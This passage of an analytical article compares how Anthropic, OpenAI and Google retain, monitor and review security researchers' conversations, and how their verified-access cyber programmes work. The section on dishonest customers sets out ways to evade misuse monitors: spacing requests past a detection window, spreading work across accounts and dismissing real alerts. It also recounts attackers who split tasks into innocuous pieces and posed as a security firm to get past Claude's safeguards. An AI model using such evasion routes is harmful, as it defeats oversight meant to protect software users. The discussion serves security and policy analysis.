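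Microsoft soon restricted its employees' use of Fable 5. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that the company worried about staff sharing customer information and other confidential material with the model. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) adds that this was not an outright ban and that Microsoft's lawyers were still assessing the risks on 11 June. The next day, Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers because of a US export-control order, then restored it on 1 July with the storage rule unchanged. Microsoft does not appear to have announced the outcome of its legal review. It runs its own human review system on Azure, so it presumably understood the limits of Anthropic's controls.

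Anthropic had admitted that the rule posed a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR while looking for patterns across requests. On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready.

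Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default minimum retention period for all Mythos-class models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in November. The temporary ZDR offer now extends to Fable 5.2, but only for eligible customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it.

### What OpenAI can read under each arrangement

OpenAI's API customers can apply for ZDR or for Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep prompts and responses out of the logs OpenAI uses to look for abuse. Modified Abuse Monitoring lets customers keep using features that store conversations, while ZDR turns some of that storage off. For example, the Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, stores each response for at least 30 days by default, and ZDR overrides that setting. Microsoft's Modified Abuse Monitoring on Azure is a separate arrangement.

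OpenAI has since added three arrangements, two of which it can impose on customers who already have an exemption. The table leaves out the exception for child abuse images.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores | What its staff may read |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No text in abuse logs; some features store conversations | Nothing from abuse logs |
| ZDR | No text, if the customer uses eligible features | No text |
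| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | No text; the customer stores it | The category and severity of an alert |
| Private Retention | Encrypted text, including flagged content and a sample of requests | No text, unless the law requires human review |
| Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag as a potential violation | The flagged text |

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", moves the stored text onto OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a customer and to use Private Retention instead. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the text if it has to. A researcher's text might therefore be protected from routine review but still be exposed by a court order.

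Safety Retention poses the greater risk to a security researcher because it restores human review. OpenAI may impose it on a customer when "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag as potentially breaking its policies or the customer's agreement. It doesn't have to establish a violation first. A company that routinely writes exploits seems more likely than a law firm to be suspected of such activity, and reviewers could then read more of its text.

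OpenAI has to send the written notice before storage begins, which gives the company a chance to stop discussing unpatched vulnerabilities with the affected models. Reviewers also can't read earlier conversations that OpenAI never stored.

### How Private Safety Processing works

Private Safety Processing adds a check to those ZDR customers already go through. When the researcher's employer sends a request, OpenAI's existing systems assess it individually. The text then goes into storage that the employer controls, and automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the employer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the employer. The employer can investigate in its own systems and send OpenAI evidence if it wants to appeal.

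OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

An alert this short cannot describe a bug. With a hypothetical 50 categories and five severity levels, only 250 different alerts would be possible. But alerts could still reveal something about a customer. If a company known for one product suddenly set off a series of severe alerts for exploit development, someone at OpenAI might guess that the company's engineers had found a serious flaw in that product.

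The monitoring software still has to read the text, so the customer has to trust it to send out only the alert. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical checks that would give customers more than a promise. These include confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the rest of the machine during processing, and remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outsider which software it is running. Tetali lists software updates among the remaining difficulties. A customer who has checked one version of the monitor would have to check the next one too, or trust someone else who has.

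Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a stronger protection called private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them. The project is at an early stage.

OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. Its documentation now lists this processing as an option for ZDR customers who set up their own storage, and refers them to a technical white paper for details of Private Retention.

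### How Anthropic's version differs

EFS also leaves the stored text with customers, who must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that customers hold the encryption keys and that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the text.

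When the software finds a possible problem, it creates a report called a Safety Case. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) says that each report includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The reports contain no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* emphasised in September that flags would go directly to the customer. According to Turow, Anthropic also gets an alert, but without the related text. In this respect EFS is similar to Private Safety Processing. The clearest difference is that Anthropic expects the customer's staff to review each case and report the result, while OpenAI describes the customer's investigation as optional.

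Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that a customer's safety records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot open themselves. Anthropic may want to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning. To investigate a flagged transcript, the customer's security team may therefore need a separate log of employees' conversations, which would contain another copy of the researcher's crash log to protect.

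Confidentiality also depends on which settings the customer chooses. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so the researcher should ask both where the employer keeps the data and whether it has turned off human review by Anthropic. EFS covers only requests through Anthropic's main Messages API, not the Files API.

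Anthropic released EFS in public beta on 23 November. It is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry. When customers use Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, the data stays in that company's environment, and its staff can't read the conversations either.

### Who decides that a flag was wrong

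Anthropic acknowledges that a person reviewing a flag "still adds value" by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. A provider that cannot see the text has to get that judgment from someone else.

The customer is often better placed to judge whether the research is authorised, because it has evidence that the prompt lacks. Its security team can look up the project, ask the researcher's manager and check whether anyone has told the maintainer. Many companies in regulated industries also told Anthropic that only their own staff could do the review, because of rules about who may see legal or financial material.

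This means that someone at the employer, rather than the provider, reads the flagged material. For most companies that is an improvement, since the employer usually has a right to know about the bug. It suits a researcher less well when a client has asked to keep the details within a team of three. Help Net Security also observes that the customer is now responsible for the alert queue.

Cases are harder when the provider can't check the signal it acts on. Suppose OpenAI receives ten severe alerts for exploit development from one customer. The alerts would have the same category and severity whether the account was stolen or a team was testing its own product. Restricting the customer would sometimes punish honest researchers, while waiting would sometimes let an attack continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details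 about how the system would handle false positives.

Appealing against a mistaken flag threatens confidentiality here too. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers would need to share relevant information with OpenAI to contest a decision or explain legitimate work. A signed authorisation or a letter from the maintainer might be enough. If it isn't, the employer has to choose between describing an unpatched vulnerability to OpenAI and losing access. Delaying the appeal would help, because the employer could explain the work in full once the maintainer had released a fix.

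### What a dishonest customer could hide

A dishonest customer could report a real attack as a false alarm. Anthropic would see only the category of harm and the customer's report, with no text to check them against. It could look for customers who dismiss every case, but a firm that does only authorised testing would honestly dismiss every case too.

An attacker could also try to avoid detection by spacing out requests. EFS analyses a rolling window of traffic, and Anthropic has not disclosed how long it is. If the window is 30 days, an attacker who sends one request every 31 days never has two in the same window. An attack that takes 12 requests, each harmless-looking on its own, would then last 341 days. Under ordinary ZDR, which has no window, the attacker could send all 12 in an afternoon. Even a short window therefore makes this method much slower. Occasional scans have the opposite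 weakness, since a fast attack might be over before the next scan begins.

Attackers can spread their work across customers as well as over time. Anthropic justified its 30-day rule partly by the need to correlate activity across accounts, which is straightforward when one company holds all the text but harder when each customer has its own storage and keys. An attacker using credentials stolen from two companies might look unremarkable in both. Anthropic could still compare alerts from the two companies, but only if the software had flagged something in each.

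These weaknesses matter less if the main threat is someone who has broken into an honest customer's account. A bank whose API key has been stolen wants to catch the thief, so it has every reason to investigate an alert properly. The design is weakest against a company set up for crime or an insider on the security team that receives the alerts. Both providers admit only approved customers, which should keep out many front companies. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and enforces its Usage Policy for customers with temporary ZDR on its Fable models.

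### Why individual researchers rarely qualify

The same approval process excludes most people who work alone. OpenAI requires prior approval for ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring, and directs applicants to its sales team. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that ZDR does not apply to any personal ChatGPT plan, free or paid. Anthropic also excludes its personal plans, even when the user works in Claude Code. An organisation can apply for the newer system on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* request page, but completing the form does not guarantee access.

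The work EFS requires is probably a bigger obstacle than its price. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, and Turow expects the cost of storing the data to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. But the customer has to run a cloud account, manage encryption keys and have someone ready to review alerts. An independent bug hunter could do the first two, but reviewing alerts makes little sense for someone working alone, since every alert would be about them and no one else could review it.

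Employees of large companies are therefore the most likely to qualify, and they often already have a security team and a legal department to protect them. A freelancer who finds a flaw in the same image library has to use a personal account or the API on default terms. Even an organisation with ZDR may have to give it up for some of its security work, because Anthropic requires data retention in any workspace that uses its verified access programme.

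## Verified access for security professionals

A verified access programme lets a provider judge a request partly by who sent it. A passport identifies the researcher, an employer can confirm that security is their job, and earlier vulnerability reports show how they handled past findings. The provider can't get this information from a crash log. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that cyber capabilities are dual use, so the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

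OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a request to write a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, OpenAI either flagged the chat or let GPT-5.5 offer safer help, such as a version scanner. A verified user got a working exploit. When that user asked GPT-5.5 to try it on a live website, the model declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, wrote the attack and tested it on a local copy.

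Verifying a user's identity doesn't show that a request is legitimate, because a verified tester can still attack a website without its owner's consent. Verification mainly makes the user accountable. A named professional has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous account holder, and can't get around a ban by opening an account with a new email address.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

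Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) on 6 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, it merged two older programmes. The original CVP loosened safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams, while Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos models. The new programme covers all three model families and has three tiers:

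| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

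For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they use controls such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify if it has recently been credited with finding a catalogued vulnerability or holds a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a client reference or a redacted document from recent work. Companies' own red teams must confirm that each test is authorised in advance. All these organisations must also attest that they run background checks. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant together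 with the US government.

Independent researchers can get only Defense Access. That tier should help the researcher find out whether the crash in the image library is a real vulnerability, but Anthropic places exploit development in the Red Team tier. Approval covers independent research on other people's software for a bug bounty or coordinated disclosure, but work for clients needs separate approval.

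The safeguards can block much more in one tier than in another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage attack exercises. Without CVP, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The exercises consisted of offensive work that Defense Access is not meant to allow, so the 46 blocks are weak evidence of how often a malware analyst in that tier would be interrupted.

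Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still wrongly block permitted work.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and in April began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and patch checking. Daybreak Red adds authorised penetration testing, exploit development and models trained specifically for security.

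OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI said Blue removed the system-level blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused most of these requests. Blue therefore does little for someone who writes advanced exploits, though it may help a lot with the simpler work it is meant for.

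Blue also doesn't loosen safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on Astra for Red, although it is working on extending them to Blue. The same restriction applies to both GPT-6.2 models. Blue members can get reduced refusals by switching to GPT-6 Sol or the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

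Individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red access as an exception. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI forbids all members to test systems without the owner's explicit permission or to build Daybreak into products for customers. It also warns that approved users may still have requests blocked, for example for being too ambiguous. Standard safeguards may apply after approval until the user or an administrator turns Daybreak on.

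### Google's Fairwind Program

Google offers narrower access. In July, The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI to Find and Fix Software* (2026) described a security model that governments and trusted partners could use only inside CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and patching vulnerabilities. With this restriction, Google can enable defensive functions and disable others, so it depends less on judging each prompt.

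*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program in September as a limited-access programme for the same kinds of user. NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that it has more than 650 partners, and that the first are government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Partners must limit use to their internal security teams and have safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. An independent researcher would not fit any of these groups, and NDTV Profit mentions no rule on data retention or human review.

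### What users give up

In return for fewer blocks, users give up some privacy. Approval ties security work to a verified person or organisation, and the provider continues to monitor it. Anthropic also requires data retention of everyone in CVP, with an exception that it has changed during the year:

- In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for the original programme, told organisations with ZDR that they were "not currently eligible" and referred them to a sales representative.
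- In October, Anthropic let organisations that already had a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models use CVP with ZDR on all the models it supports.
- By early December, Anthropic specified that this exception was for internal use. Companies that build approved defensive products for customers must leave data retention on.

Once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is generally available, eligible organisations will be able to use that instead.

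Individuals lose little under the retention rule, because Anthropic already stores their conversations. An organisation with ZDR but no exemption loses much more. It can limit CVP to one workspace, but for each project it must choose between having fewer requests blocked and having no text stored. Some companies researching an unpatched vulnerability in a widely used product may reasonably accept more blocked requests to avoid having their text stored.

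OpenAI has become more accommodating about zero data retention (ZDR). In April, it warned that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on ZDR, because it would not be able to see how customers used them. It now treats Daybreak and retention as separate settings, so approval for Daybreak does not change whether a customer has ZDR. For GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model it released to selected Red customers in November, OpenAI requires projects with ZDR to set up Private Safety Processing, which sends it alerts without the text.

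The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) adds that Daybreak customers can still opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their usage.

### Fewer blocks, but not necessarily fewer readers

These programmes promise fewer blocks, but they don't promise that fewer people will read the work, and Anthropic's rules suggest otherwise. Anthropic says most customers can't use CVP through Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock doesn't yet support "human review of automated safety flags", which the programme requires by default. This doesn't necessarily mean that a person reads every flag, but Anthropic must normally be able to have someone read any of them, unless the organisation has a retention exemption.

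Joining CVP can even increase the number of companies that may read a customer's prompts. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use with CVP. An employer that chose Google partly to keep its prompts away from Anthropic would lose that protection.

OpenAI's Daybreak guides do not cover human review of members' conversations. Unless a member has ZDR or another exemption, OpenAI's ordinary terms presumably apply, and those let staff and contractors read stored text to investigate abuse. OpenAI monitors its most capable security model especially closely, though all of this monitoring could be automated. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI has added monitoring for cyber tasks and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's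 authorisation. The Vanguard USA reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk requests.

Verification could reduce human reading if reviewers trust approved users more and close their flags without opening the text. It could also increase human reading, because work that a block would have stopped now continues and produces more text to flag. As an invented example, suppose that before approval, a block ended each exploit project after one flagged message and a person read 10% of flags, or one message for every ten projects. After approval, each project produces ten flagged messages, and reviewers read only 2% of them because the user is verified, which is one message for every five projects. Reviewers would also see more each time, since the conversation may now contain a finished exploit instead of an unanswered question.

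A provider may turn off its classifiers for approved users or only stop them from blocking requests. Anthropic offers "reduced blocking classifiers", and OpenAI described fewer refusals caused by classifiers. Under either description, classifiers could still flag a researcher's work without notifying them, so an absence of warnings does not show that flagging has stopped.

### Exclusions and mistakes

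Students and hobbyists have the most trouble qualifying. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, including younger students who compete in hacking contests. It also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Both companies require a paid plan. Help Net Security and CNA describe the individuals eligible for Anthropic's program as people with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic now lists individual researchers without that condition. If reviewers do look for a record, newcomers face a circular problem, because they may need the tools to find their first bug.

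OpenAI replies that it wants to serve defenders "large and small" and doesn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It therefore favours objective criteria, such as identity checks, over case-by-case decisions. Such criteria make favouritism less likely but still exclude people who can't meet them. Anthropic answers that everyday secure development doesn't require CVP, since anyone can use its general models to review code, patch known issues and look for flaws in their own source code. That helps students learning to write safe software more than those learning to analyse malware.

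The limits also affect people who qualify. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints from security researchers that Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The 2.0% completion rate supports their complaint for advanced exploit work. But a tier open to individuals is easier for attackers to enter, so OpenAI has a reason to offer less in it.

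Identity checks create a privacy risk. Willison (2026) notes that users verify themselves to OpenAI with a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes. A leak of these records could identify people who work on exploits, including bug hunters who publish under pseudonyms. OpenAI says the check helps it evaluate requests responsibly, but that doesn't reduce the harm from a leak. Employees may avoid this risk, because OpenAI can verify a large company as an organisation and Anthropic needs details only of the person who applies on the company's behalf.

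A provider can also reject or remove legitimate users by mistake. OpenAI apologised after a technical error in its verification process caused some individuals to lose Blue access. It invited them to reapply but didn't guarantee approval. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends that they provide stronger evidence. Applicants should be careful about what they send, because even a redacted test report can reveal which product has a flaw.

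Mistaken approvals are more dangerous, and so is the theft of an approved account, which is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. The companies rely on continued monitoring and strict login rules to limit the damage. OpenAI's physical keys make it hard to take over an account with a stolen password. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier. Until then, someone who steals a newly issued key could have up to a week to use it.

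## What human review means for an unpatched vulnerability

Providers protect a researcher's crash log with much the same rules as contracts, medical questions and customer lists. An unpatched vulnerability needs more protection than most of these, because a single reader can immediately use it to harm many people.

### Why vulnerability details differ from other secrets

A leaked flaw in a widely used image library endangers everyone who runs the library, whereas a leaked medical record harms the patient. Most of the library's users don't know the researcher exists. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and a company can change a leaked password, but these users remain exposed until the maintainer releases a fix and they install it.

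The useful part of the secret is the name of the vulnerable function, which a reviewer can remember, so a ban on copying does little to protect it. Suppose the library has 4,000 functions and an attacker needs an hour to examine each one. Finding the flaw would take about 2,000 hours on average, but only one hour for an attacker who knows the name.

Some buyers pay a great deal for knowledge of unpatched vulnerabilities. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. A crash log would sell for far less than these components, which were part of professional tools meant for the US government and its allies. But the case shows how large the temptation can be for someone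 who handles exploits at work.

A vulnerability loses much of its value as a secret when the maintainer releases a fix, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. An extra reader is therefore most dangerous during the embargo, the period in which the people who know about a flaw agree to keep it private. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, works with a maximum embargo of 90 days. The Linux kernel's security team will hold back a finished fix for only 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Anthropic can store flagged text for up to two years, so if its systems flag the researcher's chat on the first day of a 90-day embargo, the company can keep that text for the whole embargo and long afterwards.

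### The argument against review

The argument that human review endangers security research has three premises:

1. An unpatched vulnerability is safe only while few people know about it.
2. Human review adds readers whom the researcher did not choose.
3. Monitors flag the most sensitive text, so these readers see the conversations that could do the most harm.

Some open-source maintainers now doubt that secrecy is worth much for flaws that AI can find. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. If others have already found a flaw, it matters little that a human reviewer also sees it. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* quotes Torvalds as saying that duplicates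 had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, pointed to similar views among the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, the programs that look up internet addresses.

Even so, the kernel's maintainers ask reporters not to publish a reproducer, the file or program that triggers the bug, because it could cause harm. They evidently think these details are worth protecting even when the bug is no longer secret. It is also unclear whether their rule would cover a case like the image library, where the researcher found the crash by feeding in malformed files and asked an AI assistant about it only afterwards. Some of Stanley's colleagues questioned the reasoning too. They said that AI services are slow and expensive, so claiming that anyone could find the same flaw amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with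 enough time and money. Secrecy probably still matters a great deal for flaws that are hard to find.

Review adds a reader, but the extra risk may be small. Suppose six people know about the image library's flaw (the researcher, two colleagues and three maintainers), and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it through malice or carelessness. The chance of a leak is then about 0.60%. If there is a 10% chance that a reviewer reads the conversation, and the reviewer is as trustworthy as the others, the total rises to 0.61%. If the reviewer is ten times as likely to leak it, the total rises to 0.70%. These figures are invented, and the researcher can't tell which total is closer to the truth, because researchers can choose careful colleagues but know nothing about the reviewer.

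Even if a researcher keeps the bug off every AI service, the maintainer who receives the report may paste it into one. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, describes maintainers who use AI tools to write fixes and advisories. In a later message, Stanley added that developers were using public AI services on reports still under embargo, and that many resisted being told to stop.

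Flags select sensitive text, but imperfectly. A monitor rates how useful a conversation would be to an attacker and usually can't determine whether a fix exists, so reviewers will also see exploits for old flaws, malware from past incidents and exercises from hacking competitions. The few conversations that contain an unpatched vulnerability are still far easier to find among flagged text than in ordinary traffic.

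Each reviewer sees only a tiny fraction of users' conversations. This is more reassuring for an individual researcher than for the public, because a dishonest employee would find many more unpatched flaws by reviewing flagged security conversations than by reviewing random ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 40 flagged security conversations a day for 220 working days a year, and one in 500 describes an unpatched flaw in important software. The reviewer would see about 18 such flaws a year. If one in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations describes such a flaw, a colleague who reads the same number of those to judge their quality would see one about every 11 years.

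Providers also log reviewers' access and bind them to confidentiality. Past leaks give some idea of how well these protections work.

### Leaks by trusted insiders

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, so its staff handle unpatched vulnerabilities every day. In 2022, an employee stole researchers' reports and anonymously disclosed the same bugs outside the platform to claim additional bounties, according to the company's incident report, which is quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*. On 22 June, a customer complained about a threatening message from someone using the name "rzlr", who described a bug very similar to one already reported to the customer.

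HackerOne first considered whether an outsider had broken in. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* reports that the company's access logs then showed that only one employee had opened every report that customers found suspicious. The Stack reports that HackerOne identified the likely culprit within 11 hours of the complaint. It cut off the employee's access within a day and dismissed them on 30 June. The Stack also found that a Twitter account with the same handle had accused HackerOne of "baseless claims", but could not confirm how those posts related to the incident.

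HackerOne's logs were very useful for identifying the thief, but no one had detected the theft from them. The employee had started work on 4 April and contacted seven customers before anyone at HackerOne noticed. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, said that the access was central to the employee's daily job and went through systems built for that purpose, so each log entry would have looked normal. An entry showing that an AI provider's reviewer had opened a flagged exploit would also look normal.

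Logs also identify a repeat thief more reliably than someone who steals once. Suppose 100 employees have access to reports and five of them, chosen at random, open each one. If someone steals seven reports, the chance that a particular innocent employee opened all seven is less than one in a billion. If someone steals only one, the log leaves five suspects, four of them innocent.

HackerOne learned of the theft because the thief contacted the victims. If the thief had quietly sold the reports to criminals instead, customers would have had no reason to complain. A similar theft at an AI provider would be even harder to detect, because if attackers exploited the image library, its maintainer would have no reason to suspect that the details came from a chat on someone else's account.

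The known damage was limited. The employee collected a few bounties, and The Hacker News (2022) reports that HackerOne found no evidence of further misuse of the data. According to Risky Biz News, this was the first rogue employee case HackerOne had disclosed, although researchers had shared unproven rumours for years. One disclosed case at a company that holds many valuable bug reports suggests that such thefts are uncommon, but others may have gone undetected.

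A suspected leak at Microsoft, if it happened, had far worse consequences. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers sooner. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through the programme before patches were ready. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought a leak by a partner was the most likely explanation. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Childs as saying that partners were notified on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July.

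Microsoft has not confirmed this. In Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a spokesperson declined to discuss the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft had already accused one Chinese partner in the programme of breaking a non-disclosure agreement in 2012, and in 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers.

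Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. A confidentiality agreement offers little protection against a reviewer who is legally required to pass the information on. Researchers therefore have reason to ask which countries a provider's reviewers work in.

A partner programme is riskier than human review at an AI provider, because Microsoft deliberately sent details of each flaw to many companies, while most conversations on an AI service probably never reach a reviewer. Microsoft has since stopped sending proof-of-concept code to partners in countries with such reporting laws, and now gives them a general written description when it releases the patch. Researchers can likewise withhold the most dangerous details until a fix is available.

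### Leaks at AI companies

No public report appears to describe an unpatched vulnerability leaking through an AI provider's reviewers. This is only mildly reassuring, because large-scale review of cyber conversations is new, and a researcher whose bug was used in an attack could rarely tell whether a reviewer had leaked it or an attacker had found it independently.

Users' text has leaked from another kind of review. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the model's answers, sometimes seeing the whole conversation. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, saw leaked internal documents and real prompts. The text reached journalists rather than criminals, and the contractors were rating answers rather than checking for misuse. But if users' prompts can reach a reporter, confidentiality rules alone cannot guarantee that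 a vulnerability will stay with the reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

OpenAI uses an automated filter to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers before contractors see a conversation. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI admitted the filter can miss uncommon identifying information, particularly in short conversations. The contractors also receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. If the researcher has discussed the image library for weeks, a reviewer might learn about the project from an unrelated chat.

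Reports about other AI companies suggest that people who handle sensitive material talk about it, and that their employers' systems have weaknesses. Fortune (2025) describes Meta contractors telling reporters what they could see in users' chats with the company's AI. Fortune (2026) reports that outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a supplier's systems. They guessed the model's location with the help of information that hackers took from Mercor, an AI training startup. The outsiders reached a model rather than users' conversations, but a provider that sends conversations to a supplier also depends on that supplier's security.

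### The case for review

Human investigators can also stop attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few. They split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told the model they worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the campaign, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

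An honest researcher might have told the model much the same story, but investigators can also compare accounts, look at the targets and contact the organisations that own them. Some of that work presumably required people to read the conversations, because a company that tells a victim about a break-in should know what the attackers did, and an automated alert about "exploit development" would not be much help with that.

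The case supports human review of sustained, suspicious activity more strongly than it supports reading a single flagged conversation about a crash, because the investigation concerned a coordinated campaign against many organisations.

Review can also help the researcher directly, since a reviewer can clear a mistaken flag before it leads to a ban. A reviewer might discover that an attacker has found the same flaw and is using Claude or ChatGPT to exploit it. The provider could then warn the maintainer that an attacker already knows about the flaw.

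These benefits seem to justify some human review, but not every reviewer needs to see every detail. A provider could first show a reviewer an automated summary with the product's name, file paths and code removed. The reviewer could probably clear many innocent cases from the summary alone. If the activity still looked suspicious, a second person could approve access to the full text.

### What disclosure rules and contracts allow

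A researcher may have promised a maintainer, client or bounty programme to keep the bug secret. Whether pasting the details into an AI assistant breaks that promise depends on how it is worded, and many such agreements were written before AI assistants existed.

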